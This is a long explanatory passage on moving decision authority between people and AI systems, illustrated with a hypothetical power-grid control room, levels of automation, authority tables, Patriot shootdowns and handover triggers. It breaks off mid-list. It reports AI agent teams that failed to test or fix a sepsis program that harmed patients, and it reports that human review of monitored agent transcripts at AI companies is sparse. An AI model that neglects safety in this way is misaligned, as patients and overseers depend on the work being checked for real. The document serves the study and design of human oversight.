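# Shifting decision authority between people and AI when conditions change, and rehearsing the shift

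## What it means for decision authority to move between people and AI

Organisations now let AI systems make and carry out decisions, such as which power line takes the load, whether a payment goes through, and when a car changes lane. *Decision authority* is the recognised right to make a given decision and have it carried out. A *handover* is any transfer of that right between people and an AI system, in either direction. Some handovers happen without time pressure, such as when a company puts a new system into service. The difficult ones happen during the work, because an emergency has begun or because the AI has failed or met conditions its builders did not plan for. Engineers and psychologists have studied these handovers for decades, mostly in aircraft, process plants and cars. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step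 work with little supervision.

In a hypothetical control room for a regional power grid, an AI system monitors the load on every line and reroutes power by opening and closing substation switches without asking anyone. Two operators have a map of the grid and a short log of the AI's actions, but none of the entries requires them to act. Then an ice storm knocks out the sensors at a dozen substations. The AI keeps computing, but its readings from those substations no longer update. The shift supervisor notices and announces that the operators will make the decisions from now on.

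If the announcement is all that changes, the operators have the right to decide but almost no way to use it. The AI keeps sending switching orders, so the operators have to find each one in the log and reverse it afterwards. One of them closes a switch to relieve a line, and a few seconds later the AI opens it again. The map stays green because it uses the same frozen readings, and the field crews who can see the ice are phoning a maintenance office on another floor.

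The interaction pattern and the information flow had to change along with the right to decide. The *interaction pattern* is how people and AI work together at a given moment. The AI should have switched from acting to proposing actions, or done neither. The *information flow* is who tells whom what, when and in what form. The operators needed to see which readings were dead, and they needed the crews on the phone. The same requirement applies when authority returns to the AI. Once the sensors are back, someone has to make sure that the AI's model of the grid includes every switch the operators threw by hand.

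### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Authority is different from ability, which is having the skill and means to do something well. The AI in the control room lost the ability to route power when its sensors froze, but it kept the authority until the supervisor spoke up. An agent can also have ability without authority. Developers of AI systems for scientific work often assign roles to several agents, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a "critic" agent may identify a problem but have no authority to stop the workflow. The role label describes what the agent is supposed to be good at but doesn't specify what it may decide.

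Physical control is also distinct from decision authority, since whoever moves the switch may be acting on somebody else's decision. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) separates the local control needed to carry out an operation from the higher-order power to set the goal, judge the result and say when to stop. An AI can do most of the operations while a person keeps that power. An AI can also gain influence over the decision by framing the problem or recommending when to stop, even if its share of the operations barely changes. For example, an operator who approves two hundred proposals in a shift has full formal authority, but if the AI drew up every shortlist, it did much of the deciding before the operator looked.

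Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, hold that only people bear it, and that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines. On that view, a handover to an AI moves the authority but leaves the responsibility with the operators, their managers or the manufacturer. So a sensible design rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or answer for more than they had the authority and ability to affect. The supervisor's bare announcement breaks this rule because it makes two people answerable for a grid they cannot see.

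The announcement was itself an exercise of authority, one that plans often omit. The right to decide how to route power is separate from the right to decide who may route it, and different people may hold the two.

### Levels of automation, and the quarrel over them

People usually describe how much a machine does by its level of automation, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as the amount of control or authority a system has for a given task. The classic scale, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and reprinted in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before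 it acts. At level 7 it acts and must then inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores people.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 are recognisable interaction patterns, but levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale therefore puts decision authority and information flow on a single line, although they can change separately and needed to change together in the control room.

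Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticize the practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing tasks accordingly. The method assumes that a task can move between person and machine without changing anything else, but they argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills. Bradshaw and colleagues call this assumption the "substitution myth" and criticize levels in particular for relying on it. They also cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and recommended that it abandon its debate over how to define levels. According to the board, a mission consists of many functions that run at once and keep changing, and each can have its own split between person and computer.

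If the critics are right, handing decisions back to people does not restore the arrangement that existed before the AI. Operators who gave up switching two years ago have had a different job since then, and that job has changed how they do the old one when they return to it.

The National Academies summarise four arguments for levels of automation made by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who published their own scale in 1999. Levels give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function. Researchers can use levels to measure systematically how automation affects workload, performance and *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on. The level can change over time, so the division of work need not be fixed. Finally, designers have to choose some level, whether or not they call it that.

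The National Academies' committee writes that these points refute the critics, in a chapter that takes its main diagram and summary table from Endsley. That claim is too strong, but the reply has merit. It is hard to accuse researchers of treating people and machines as interchangeable when they have mainly studied how people deteriorate under automation.

It is less clear whether their findings hold outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed the 18 studies in a leading meta-analysis and found that only four used participants other than students. Across those four and their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, they saw little sign that the level of automation predicted performance, workload or awareness in complex work. Five studies are weak evidence for a negative conclusion too, especially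 about handovers, because only one of them, with air traffic controllers, has a result for how people performed after returning to manual work. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a working group for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of automation levels for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots switch autopilot, autothrottle and other systems on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ordered scale.

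The two camps are now closer than their language suggests. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley has the designer choose a level for each function and allows the level for a task to change as needed. This is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, treats levels as one design method among several. The same slides record an objection by Neelam Naikar that bears directly on handovers, which is that levels describe who *does* each task but not who *can* do it when conditions change.

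For planning, a level is adequate shorthand for how people and AI interact on one decision at one moment, but not for a whole control room, where the AI might adjust voltage by itself and only advise on cutting off a hospital's supply.

### Who changes the division of work

In *adaptive automation*, the system changes the division of work during operation, using criteria its designers built in. The National Academies give the example of a US Air Force system that takes over a fighter's flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In *adaptable automation*, the human operator sets the level of automation. If a grid AI's sensors froze, an adaptive system would detect the fault and switch itself to giving advice, while an adaptable one would need the supervisor to make the switch. People can prepare for a change they start themselves, but they may be too busy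 to start it.

Both kinds can move work in either direction. Some authors usually use "takeover" when a person takes the work from the machine and "handover" for the reverse. Others use "handover" for both, so readers need to check which way the authority is moving.

People can usually give an AI agent partial control over decisions. Older transfer-of-control rules weigh the quality of a decision against delay and the effort of coordinating. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adapting these rules to govern when an agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. The adapted rules would have to account for whether an action can be undone and whether a person is available to answer. The paper adds that an agent pursuing greater autonomy must still respect the limits its user chose.

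### Out of the loop

All of this assumes that the person who receives authority can use it. A person who has been monitoring automation is *out of the loop* when they no longer know the situation well enough to take over. The National Academies attribute this to lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, systems that show too little of what they are doing, and people being less engaged when they watch than when they act.

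Most later work starts from an argument Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, including handling abnormal conditions. The operator also does less and less of the ordinary work that would have maintained the skills needed for those tasks. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, but one who is out of practice may make it oscillate, and then cannot easily tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from their own last correction. Yet operators generally have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

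Someone taking over a process needs to know its current state, which is a separate problem from having the skill to run it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has just been called to the desk by an alarm has had no such time to prepare, and must act on minimal information or wait. In the grid control room, the supervisor can transfer authority in one sentence, but the operators may need until half past four to understand the situation well enough to use it.

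Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training. She based her argument on process-control studies and practical examples, and did not measure how fast a given skill fades, but her central point has held up. Endsley later described an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. According to the National Academies, keeping people partly involved helps their awareness, though generally not enough to solve the problem.

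### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When an agent consults someone near the end of such a task, that person may have missed a day's worth of skilled work, including the choices that led to the question. A grid operator who has been out of the loop for an hour has less to catch up on, because they have missed only an hour of activity on a grid they already know.

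*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to this situation. An agent's user is usually also its overseer, and has to approve one request after another while trying to do other work, until they approve out of habit. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its stated plan. This is a position paper and the evidence on agents is still preliminary, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described, except that people have less time to catch up.

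*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a company can hand to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as whether to release a model. Companies have largely handed over the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by its own estimate its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The report's summary interprets that rise as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions too. Its later pages are more careful, stating that people still set the broader direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Leading the work involves control and ability, but does not by itself give an agent the authority to approve a release.

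Still, people face steady pressure to hand over the decisions they have kept. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so every decision a person keeps delays the work. Human review has already declined. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's figures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Anyone who had to take a decision back from those agents at short notice would start with that sample and whatever the agents had reported.

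## Setting out in advance who decides in each condition

The supervisor in the ice storm had to work out on the spot who should decide what, who could send switching orders and who should phone the field crews. An organisation can settle most of this beforehand in an *authority table*, which records, for each decision and each set of working conditions, who decides, who may veto and who may change the arrangement. Filling in the table is fairly quick, but finding out whether people can do what it assigns them takes much longer.

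### Building the table

The first step is to list the decisions, meaning choices that could reasonably go another way and that someone may have to defend afterwards. The list would include "cut power to the industrial estate" but not "monitor the grid". In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, who include staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, describe what engineers can do about an overloaded line. They can change how the lines connect, order power stations to produce more or less, draw on batteries, or limit consumption. These are the four decisions for the hypothetical control room.

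A decision is worth splitting when different parties should hold its parts. Otherwise, the extra columns only make the table harder to use. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) breaks a drone's mission to photograph a target into smaller tasks. The drone's supervisor might insist on approving how it takes off, leave it free to choose its route, and let it only recommend how to take the pictures.

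The *operating states* come next. These are named sets of conditions, each with its own division of authority, so two states with identical entries are the same state. In the control room's normal state, the grid would survive the loss of any single line. In the strained state, everything is within limits, but one more failure would overload something. In an emergency, a line is already overloaded or customers have lost power. The AI counts as unavailable if it has crashed, has lost its connection, or is computing from readings that have stopped updating, as it was in the storm. Each boundary between states needs a measurement that people can check, such as the number of dead sensors.

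States usually describe equipment and weather, but the condition of the staff matters too. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the US Air Force's guidance on using autonomous wingmen, the uncrewed aircraft that accompany a fighter pilot, should account for how much attention the operator has to spare. By the same reasoning, a control room with one operator off sick may belong in the strained state even on a calm day.

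For each decision in each state, the table's writers then fill in who observes, who recommends, who decides, who acts, who may veto and who may change the arrangement. The roles are listed separately because different parties often hold them. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn and colleagues showed experts three ways of dividing the work on an uncrewed naval vessel. The experts thought the most realistic was the one that used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. They were judging realism, not measuring crew performance, but their view fits the criticism that a single level of automation can't describe a whole control room.

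Miller offers a vocabulary of seven grades for the entries:

- *Full*: the subordinate decides and acts without having to tell anyone.
- *Inform*: the subordinate does the same but must report it.
- *Override*: the subordinate goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in.
- *Approval*: the subordinate plans, then waits for the supervisor to agree.
- *Recommend*: the subordinate suggests, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it.
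- *Monitor*: the supervisor plans and acts while the subordinate watches and comments.
- *None*: the supervisor delegates nothing.

These resemble Sheridan and Verplank's levels, but Miller deliberately leaves open whether the person or the machine is the subordinate, so an operator who reroutes power by hand can keep the AI on *monitor*, where it checks each move. For Miller, a party's authority also includes the resources it may use. An assistant who can spend $5,000 without asking has more authority than one who must ask before spending more than $100, even if both are booking the same trip. The equivalent in the control room is how far the AI may drain the batteries.

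A simplified table for the control room might look like this. The entries are illustrative, and no grid operator's rules lie behind them.

| Operating state | Reroute power | Use the batteries | Change power station output | Cut off customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI decides and acts, then reports | AI decides and acts, then reports | AI recommends, operator decides | Not permitted |
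| Strained | AI acts unless an operator vetoes within 20 seconds | AI decides and acts, down to 40% charge | AI plans, operator approves, AI sends the order | AI prepares a list, nobody acts on it |
| Emergency | AI recommends, operator decides and acts | AI decides and acts, down to 10% charge | Operator decides and phones the station | AI recommends, supervisor decides, operator acts |
| AI unavailable | Operator decides and acts, using crew reports where readings are dead | Operator decides and acts | Operator decides and phones the station | Supervisor decides, operator acts |

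Authority over rerouting moves to people as conditions get worse, but the AI keeps authority over the batteries and gains more of it in an emergency. Batteries respond quickly and the operators can recharge them later, so a poor decision does little harm compared with a slow one. This makes the simpler rule, that people take over in an emergency, a worse choice.

Each cell summarises a full entry that answers all six questions. In the entry for cutting off customers in an emergency, the AI and the field crews observe. The AI recommends a list of districts, the shift supervisor decides, and an operator opens the switches. The control centre's manager may veto the decision, and only the manager may change who makes it.

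Each entry should name a post that one identifiable person holds on each shift. The first principle of *HAIF*, Bara's (2026) framework for teams that mix people and AI, is that every AI output has a named human owner. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field, but grid operators already do something similar. Mussi and colleagues report that when several operators have to coordinate, operating rules fix the lead operator in advance, for example by geography or by escalation to management. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026) instead includes a state called co-leadership, in which neither the person nor the AI can decide alone. That might suit a treatment plan that a hospital team discusses over several days. On a grid, someone still has to break the tie before the line overheats, so a cell that shares authority should also name who does so. More usefully, the same paper proposes a log that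 records every change of authority, what triggered it and why, so that an investigator could tell which row was in force at the time.

### Checking each cell for consistency

A filled-in table can still assign people things they can't do. Engineers who worked on highly automated cars in HAVEit, a European research project, use a consistency test for this. For each party, it requires that

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

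The supervisor's announcement in the ice storm broke this rule. Ability here includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. The test also covers control, meaning actual influence over events. Whoever exercises control needs the ability and authority to do so, and whoever exercises more control should carry more of the responsibility.

The strained cell for rerouting fails because operators can't check a move before their veto expires. Suppose the AI makes 40 switching moves an hour when the grid is strained, and an operator needs three minutes to check each one in the simulator. Checking them all would take 120 minutes of work per hour, which would occupy two operators full time. Even then, the veto on each move would expire after 20 seconds, well before the check was done. The operators will probably still get the blame for a bad move.

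This kind of cell is tempting because it looks like human oversight. One fix is to admit that the AI is deciding, change the entry to *inform*, and make the engineering manager who set the AI's limits accountable for moves within them. Another is to have the AI combine its moves into three or four larger plans an hour and wait for approval of each. The second fix is slower, but is better if a bad move could black out a district before anyone can reverse it.

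A cell can also fail because the person it names can't be reached in time. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide" for every grid action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. A cell that gives the decision to a manager who can't be reached before then will fail, however skilled the manager is.

The HAVEit engineers knowingly broke their own rule once. In an emergency, their car could take full control because the driver would react too late, yet the driver kept the right to override it. The engineers accepted this inconsistency because regulation and liability law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation. A table of who decides in each condition can include an exception like this if someone writes down the reason, so that people don't mistake the exception for a safeguard.

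### Delegating by plays

People won't consult a table cell by cell while lines are overloading. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to machines by calling *plays*, as sports teams do. A play is an agreed pattern of behaviour with a short name. Miller's example in *Trust and Delegation* (2014) is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws one of them a long pass. The call leaves open who runs where and who gets the ball, but it rules out a running play, even one that would gain a lot of ground. The captain can add detail, such as which routes four of the players should take, but this makes the call longer.

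In the control room, a play called "protect the hospital" might let the AI reroute power and drain the batteries as it sees fit, as long as it leaves the hospital's two supply lines alone and cuts nobody off. Calling this play would set several cells of the table at once, and operators would know what to expect, so they could spot departures more easily. Miller describes anaesthesiologists who supervise several subordinates in this way. They review each plan at the start, hear periodic updates, and may be interrupted only for a significant deviation.

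In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which each participant supervised up to eight robots. Plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. Participants did better still when they could mix plays with steering robots by hand, though their workload rose slightly. With four robots, participants did better with a flexible interface than with restricted ones, but the advantage disappeared with eight, probably because people watching eight robots had no attention left for using the flexibility.

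Plays also helped in a later NASA report, *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), in which six pairs of young men shared a pool of simulated drones and scored highest when they could call plays. The participants were regular video game players with no military or piloting experience. The researchers had expected the value of plays to depend on how well the available ones suited the task, and that dependence is the method's weak point. A team that normally calls plays may be slow to notice that one no longer fits, and may be out of practice at working without it.

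In other experiments, plays reduced workload even in conditions they were not designed for, according to the National Academies. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because people may also have a low workload when they haven't noticed a problem. The same National Academies committee lists the effect of plays on situation awareness as an open question, and warns that people who queue up tasks for automation may be less likely to detect that they need to step in. The flag experiment gives better guidance for writing a table. Operators should keep manual control in every state where a play is available, with the permissions and practice to use it.

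### Why the table belongs at the design stage

Every entry in the table depends on equipment and agreements that someone has to arrange months earlier. In the bottom row, an operator reroutes power without the AI, which is possible only if operators have their own accounts with permission to send switching commands and at least one display gets its data directly from the substations. If the only working map is the AI's, operators lose it along with the AI. Crews also need the control room's number, and someone there has to be free to take their reports.

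The contract with the supplier matters as much as the system's technical design in settling who can decide. If only the supplier's engineers can switch the AI from acting to advising, a supervisor who needs to take over rerouting at night depends on the supplier having staff available. The supplier may also hold the log of what the AI did, which the operators need in order to take over from it. A purchaser can require access to both the switch and the log before signing the contract, but has much less leverage afterwards. If the table of who decides in each condition is drafted after delivery, it will mostly record the handovers the system already allows.

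Another reason to set this out in advance applies to decisions that are too fast for people. In *Losing the Loop*, an opinion piece on military AI, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to design and policy. When the AI reroutes power by itself in the normal state, the last human decision was to set its limits, so the entry should name the person who set them.

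The Patriot, a US Army air defence system, shows what can happen when work done in advance doesn't fit the conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

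The crew had formal authority to hold their fire, but the board's findings show that they had little to help them judge when to do so. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which the board thought much too broad for Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked information about the wider airspace. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

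In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That division of authority would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the Army used it in Iraq, where Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

The F/A-18 case involved the authority mode more directly. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer at a higher headquarters saw what looked like a ballistic missile and told a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. The order was meant to ready the launchers, but it also gave the automated system the decision to shoot.

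John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's work on human factors in the shootdowns, blamed what he called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated functions, and commanders had used them, without working out what the crew would still have to do. The Army had also treated routine drills as enough preparation for operating an automated system, whereas Hawley argued, most fully in *Patriot Wars* (2017), that supervising one takes more expertise than running a manual one. The Defense Science Board recommended involving operators more and changing software, displays and training to support this. Hawley's analysis explains why the training is essential, since a stronger right to intervene would not have made the same crew any better at intervening.

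### Why each cell needs one name

Experiments with teams of AI agents provide evidence on what happens when an assignment is vague. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, all using the same model.

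The programs built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with two Opus models, and 5 points or less with the two weakest models. But more capable models don't reliably have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

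The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. The link was much weaker in the recommender task.

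Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including having agents review each other's code. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average, though the effect was uneven across models. Combining the safety lead with a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, in anyone's module, did not close the gap. Those coders had much the same permission as the safety lead, so the lead seems to have helped because it alone had the job.

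Another failed version required coders to report safety concerns to the project manager agent, which would decide what to do. The project manager could read the files but not edit them, and it depended on coders to notice problems. Srinivasan and colleagues don't put it this way, but that arrangement does poorly on the consistency test because the agent responsible for safety was less able to ensure it than the agents reporting to it.

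All the models were Anthropic's, an AI labelled the agents' behaviour, and the agents were writing software rather than running a grid. The study therefore can't show how people would behave, although the researchers borrowed the idea from older work on human bystanders. It is direct evidence against using entries such as "all agents" or "the team" in tables that include several AI agents.

### Conditions that nobody listed

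People who have run control rooms will object that the emergency that matters is the one the table doesn't list. Bainbridge's argument strengthens this objection. If someone could list every abnormal condition and the right response to it, the designers would have automated those responses, so a table is most complete for the conditions in which people need it least.

Miller accepts that instructions covering every contingency would amount to a computer program, and that giving them would take longer than doing the job. People manage with short instructions because they share rules and priorities that nobody has to state. For example, a quarterback who can't throw the long pass the captain called may run with the ball instead, because running serves the same purpose. Some machines have a simple equivalent, such as drones that fly to a set point when they lose their control signal.

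An authority table can cover unlisted conditions with a default row and a named person who may improvise. For the control room, the default row might be: "In any condition not listed, the AI starts no new actions and keeps reporting. The shift supervisor decides everything and may depart from written procedure, but must phone the manager before cutting off a hospital." This row gives the supervisor wide authority but keeps the limit the organisation cares about most. A similar default column would cover unlisted decisions.

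The default row has to pass the consistency test too, which is difficult because it hands everything to a supervisor who may have been out of the loop for hours. The AI's part in that row should therefore be to enter a *safe state*, a condition that the system can reach and hold without a decision from anyone. A car can do this by parking, but a power grid can't stop in the same way. An overloaded line heats up and eventually disconnects itself, so keeping the grid as it is may only delay the problem by some minutes. Continuing the work without the AI then requires a separate plan.

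The person who improvises also needs spare attention. In the flag experiment, the benefit of flexibility had disappeared by the time people supervised eight robots. If the supervisor is also handling the phones and approving every change in power station output, the right to improvise won't help much. The default row should include moving those jobs to someone else.

The objection still has some force, because a default row only helps if someone recognises that the listed rows don't fit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which they had been trained to respond to, and they had no sign that they were in an unlisted condition. It would help to write beside each row what would show that it is the wrong one, and to let the named person set aside a row that appears to fit. But a crew with a minute to decide may not have time for either. For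 decisions that fast, most of the protection has to come from limits that people build into the system beforehand, such as a narrower definition of what counts as a missile.

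## Deciding when authority should move and who may move it

Work moves from one row of an authority table to another only when a *trigger*, an observable event or measurement, starts a handover. In the ice storm, the trigger was a supervisor happening to notice the frozen readings. If the supervisor had been at lunch, the AI might have gone on rerouting power for another hour. Choosing triggers in advance means deciding what to watch, who may act on it, and how unreliable the AI has to become before people would do better. That threshold depends on the people as much as on the AI.

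### What can start a handover

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) sorts triggers by whether they come from the operator, the system, the environment, the task, or the time and place. The table below divides them differently because an AI's performance and its confidence fail as triggers in different ways. The control-room examples are illustrative.

| Trigger | Control-room example | How it fails |
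|---|---|---|
| Change in the outside world | Forecast of heavy ice | Many false alarms if the limit is low, late alarms if it is high |
| Falling AI performance | Load predictions miss by over 5% for ten minutes | Late, because errors have to accumulate first |
| Falling AI confidence | The AI rates its own plan below 80% | Silent when the AI is confidently wrong |
| Conflicting sensors | The two ends of a line report different flows | Silent when the sensors fail together |
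| Human workload | Five phone calls are waiting | Ambiguous, because a busy team may be coping well |
| Elapsed time | Operators reroute by hand for 20 minutes each shift | Unrelated to whether anything is wrong |
| A person's order | The supervisor takes over | Late, if the person is busy or hasn't noticed |

An external trigger works best when it measures something very close to the danger itself. In an example from Feigh and colleagues, wind turbines turn their blades out of the wind when it exceeds a set speed, and wind speed is what would damage them. An ice forecast is much less closely tied to sensor failure.

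Using an AI's performance to decide when authority should move requires someone to compare its decisions with how things turned out. An AI agent six hours into a software task may not have produced anything that people can check. The AI's confidence is available sooner, and Feigh and colleagues describe a naval system for classifying targets that switches to manual mode when it has difficulty identifying one. This switch catches only the difficulties that the system can detect, so it would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003 if the aircraft's flight path fitted the Patriot's overly broad criteria for a missile.

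*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* distinguishes between the confidence someone expresses and their ability to tell their right judgments from their wrong ones. An organisation can test an AI for this ability by checking whether the plans it rated highly worked more often than those it rated poorly. The test has to include bad conditions, because an AI that rates plans accurately on calm days may not do so in an ice storm.

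Conflicting sensors are a useful warning, but agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than it looks, because several signals may move together when they share a fault or respond to the same irrelevant change. Vogl (2026) makes this point in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* about devices that monitor a pilot's brain, heart and eyes. Similarly, a dozen of the frozen substations agreed with the AI's map because they weren't updating.

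Signals from the operator's body are also hard to act on because the right response depends on their cause. *Adaptive automation*, a 2018 study of distracted driving, describes systems that return control to an inattentive person to re-engage them, and systems that take it from an overloaded one. If the software misreads the signal, it may move authority in the wrong direction. Vogl cites a comparison in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, though the benefits varied by task. A system that keeps updating its estimate of an operator's normal state may also come to treat growing fatigue as normal. Vogl therefore proposes that software should have to pass separate checks before it infers a mental state, predicts a danger or acts on the prediction. The proposal is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes.

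A fixed schedule is a poor way to detect danger, but scheduled handovers can make unplanned ones safer by giving people practice. The National Academies report that adding periods of manual work to automated tasks can keep people engaged and preserve their skills. These handovers can be scheduled for times when conditions are calm.

A person's order is the most flexible trigger, because people can respond to things that nobody thought to measure. It can also start an unintended handover, as the order to ready the Patriot launchers did.

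### Who pulls the trigger

The evidence is divided on whether the system or the operator should start a shift in authority. The National Academies cite *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022), which reviewed studies comparing the two approaches. People generally had a lower workload, performed better and were more satisfied when they set the level of automation themselves, but Calhoun cautioned that the research base was limited.

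The same committee reports that operators can become too busy to make the change themselves. This exception matters more in an emergency than the average result does. Setting the level is itself a task, so an operator who most needs to pass work to the AI has to stop to arrange it. An operator absorbed in phone calls may also miss the moment to take work back.

There is also some reason to doubt the average result. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment in which operators who set their own level of automation often chose the highest one. Their workload was low because they had handed over most of the job, which is poor preparation for taking it back. Melman and colleagues also quote a review that reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Calhoun's. It found substantial evidence of benefits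 when the system makes the change, and no comparable evidence when people do.

Their own experiment put 24 young drivers in a simulator whose steering could be set to respond slowly or quickly. In one condition, the car switched settings at fixed points on the road. In another, the driver switched them by pressing a button, and an arrow showed when the automatic version would have switched, so drivers had the same information either way. On curves, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched settings. Many still ranked the automatic version low. Only the steering setting changed, and the driver steered throughout. The automatic trigger was also never wrong, because the experimenters knew where the curves were.

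Much of the disagreement may come from the quality of the triggers. In the earlier experiment that Melman and colleagues describe, operators had a higher workload when the machine made the changes than when they did, and they found the machine's criteria confusing or inappropriate. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload. It also found that trust was healthier when people could see why a change had happened and could override it quickly, and that switching based on performance could erode trust if it was opaque or badly timed.

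A compromise is to let the system propose the change and a person confirm it. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tried this in a pilot study with a flight simulator. An AI recommended taking over altitude and heading, and the pilot accepted or refused. Average performance was 89%, compared with 81% when pilots switched on a simpler autopilot themselves and 64% with no assistance. But the AI that made recommendations was also more capable than the simpler autopilot, because it could fly the aircraft to its next goal. Pilots also always used it last, after flying the same mission with the other two versions. Better automation or practice could explain much of the gain.

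A third party can also make the choice. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained an AI manager to choose whether a simulated human driver or an automated one should have control. The manager chose again only when the car broke a safety limit, such as following another vehicle too closely, and its training rewarded it for intervening rarely. In some cases the managed team scored up to 187% of what its better driver scored alone. This design avoids constant switching, but the manager acts only after a violation, so the limits need enough margin for the next driver to recover.

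In a control room, who may start a handover can sensibly depend on how much time is available. If harm would occur before anyone could respond, the system has to make the handover itself, as the US Air Force's ground-collision system does. If there are a few minutes, it can raise the alarm and propose the handover to a named person. In either case, operators should be able to take authority without first proving that the AI is wrong.

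### When a handover is worth its cost

Whoever pulls the trigger needs to know where to set it. A simple rule compares the expected loss from leaving one decision with the AI and the expected loss from giving it to a person. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong.
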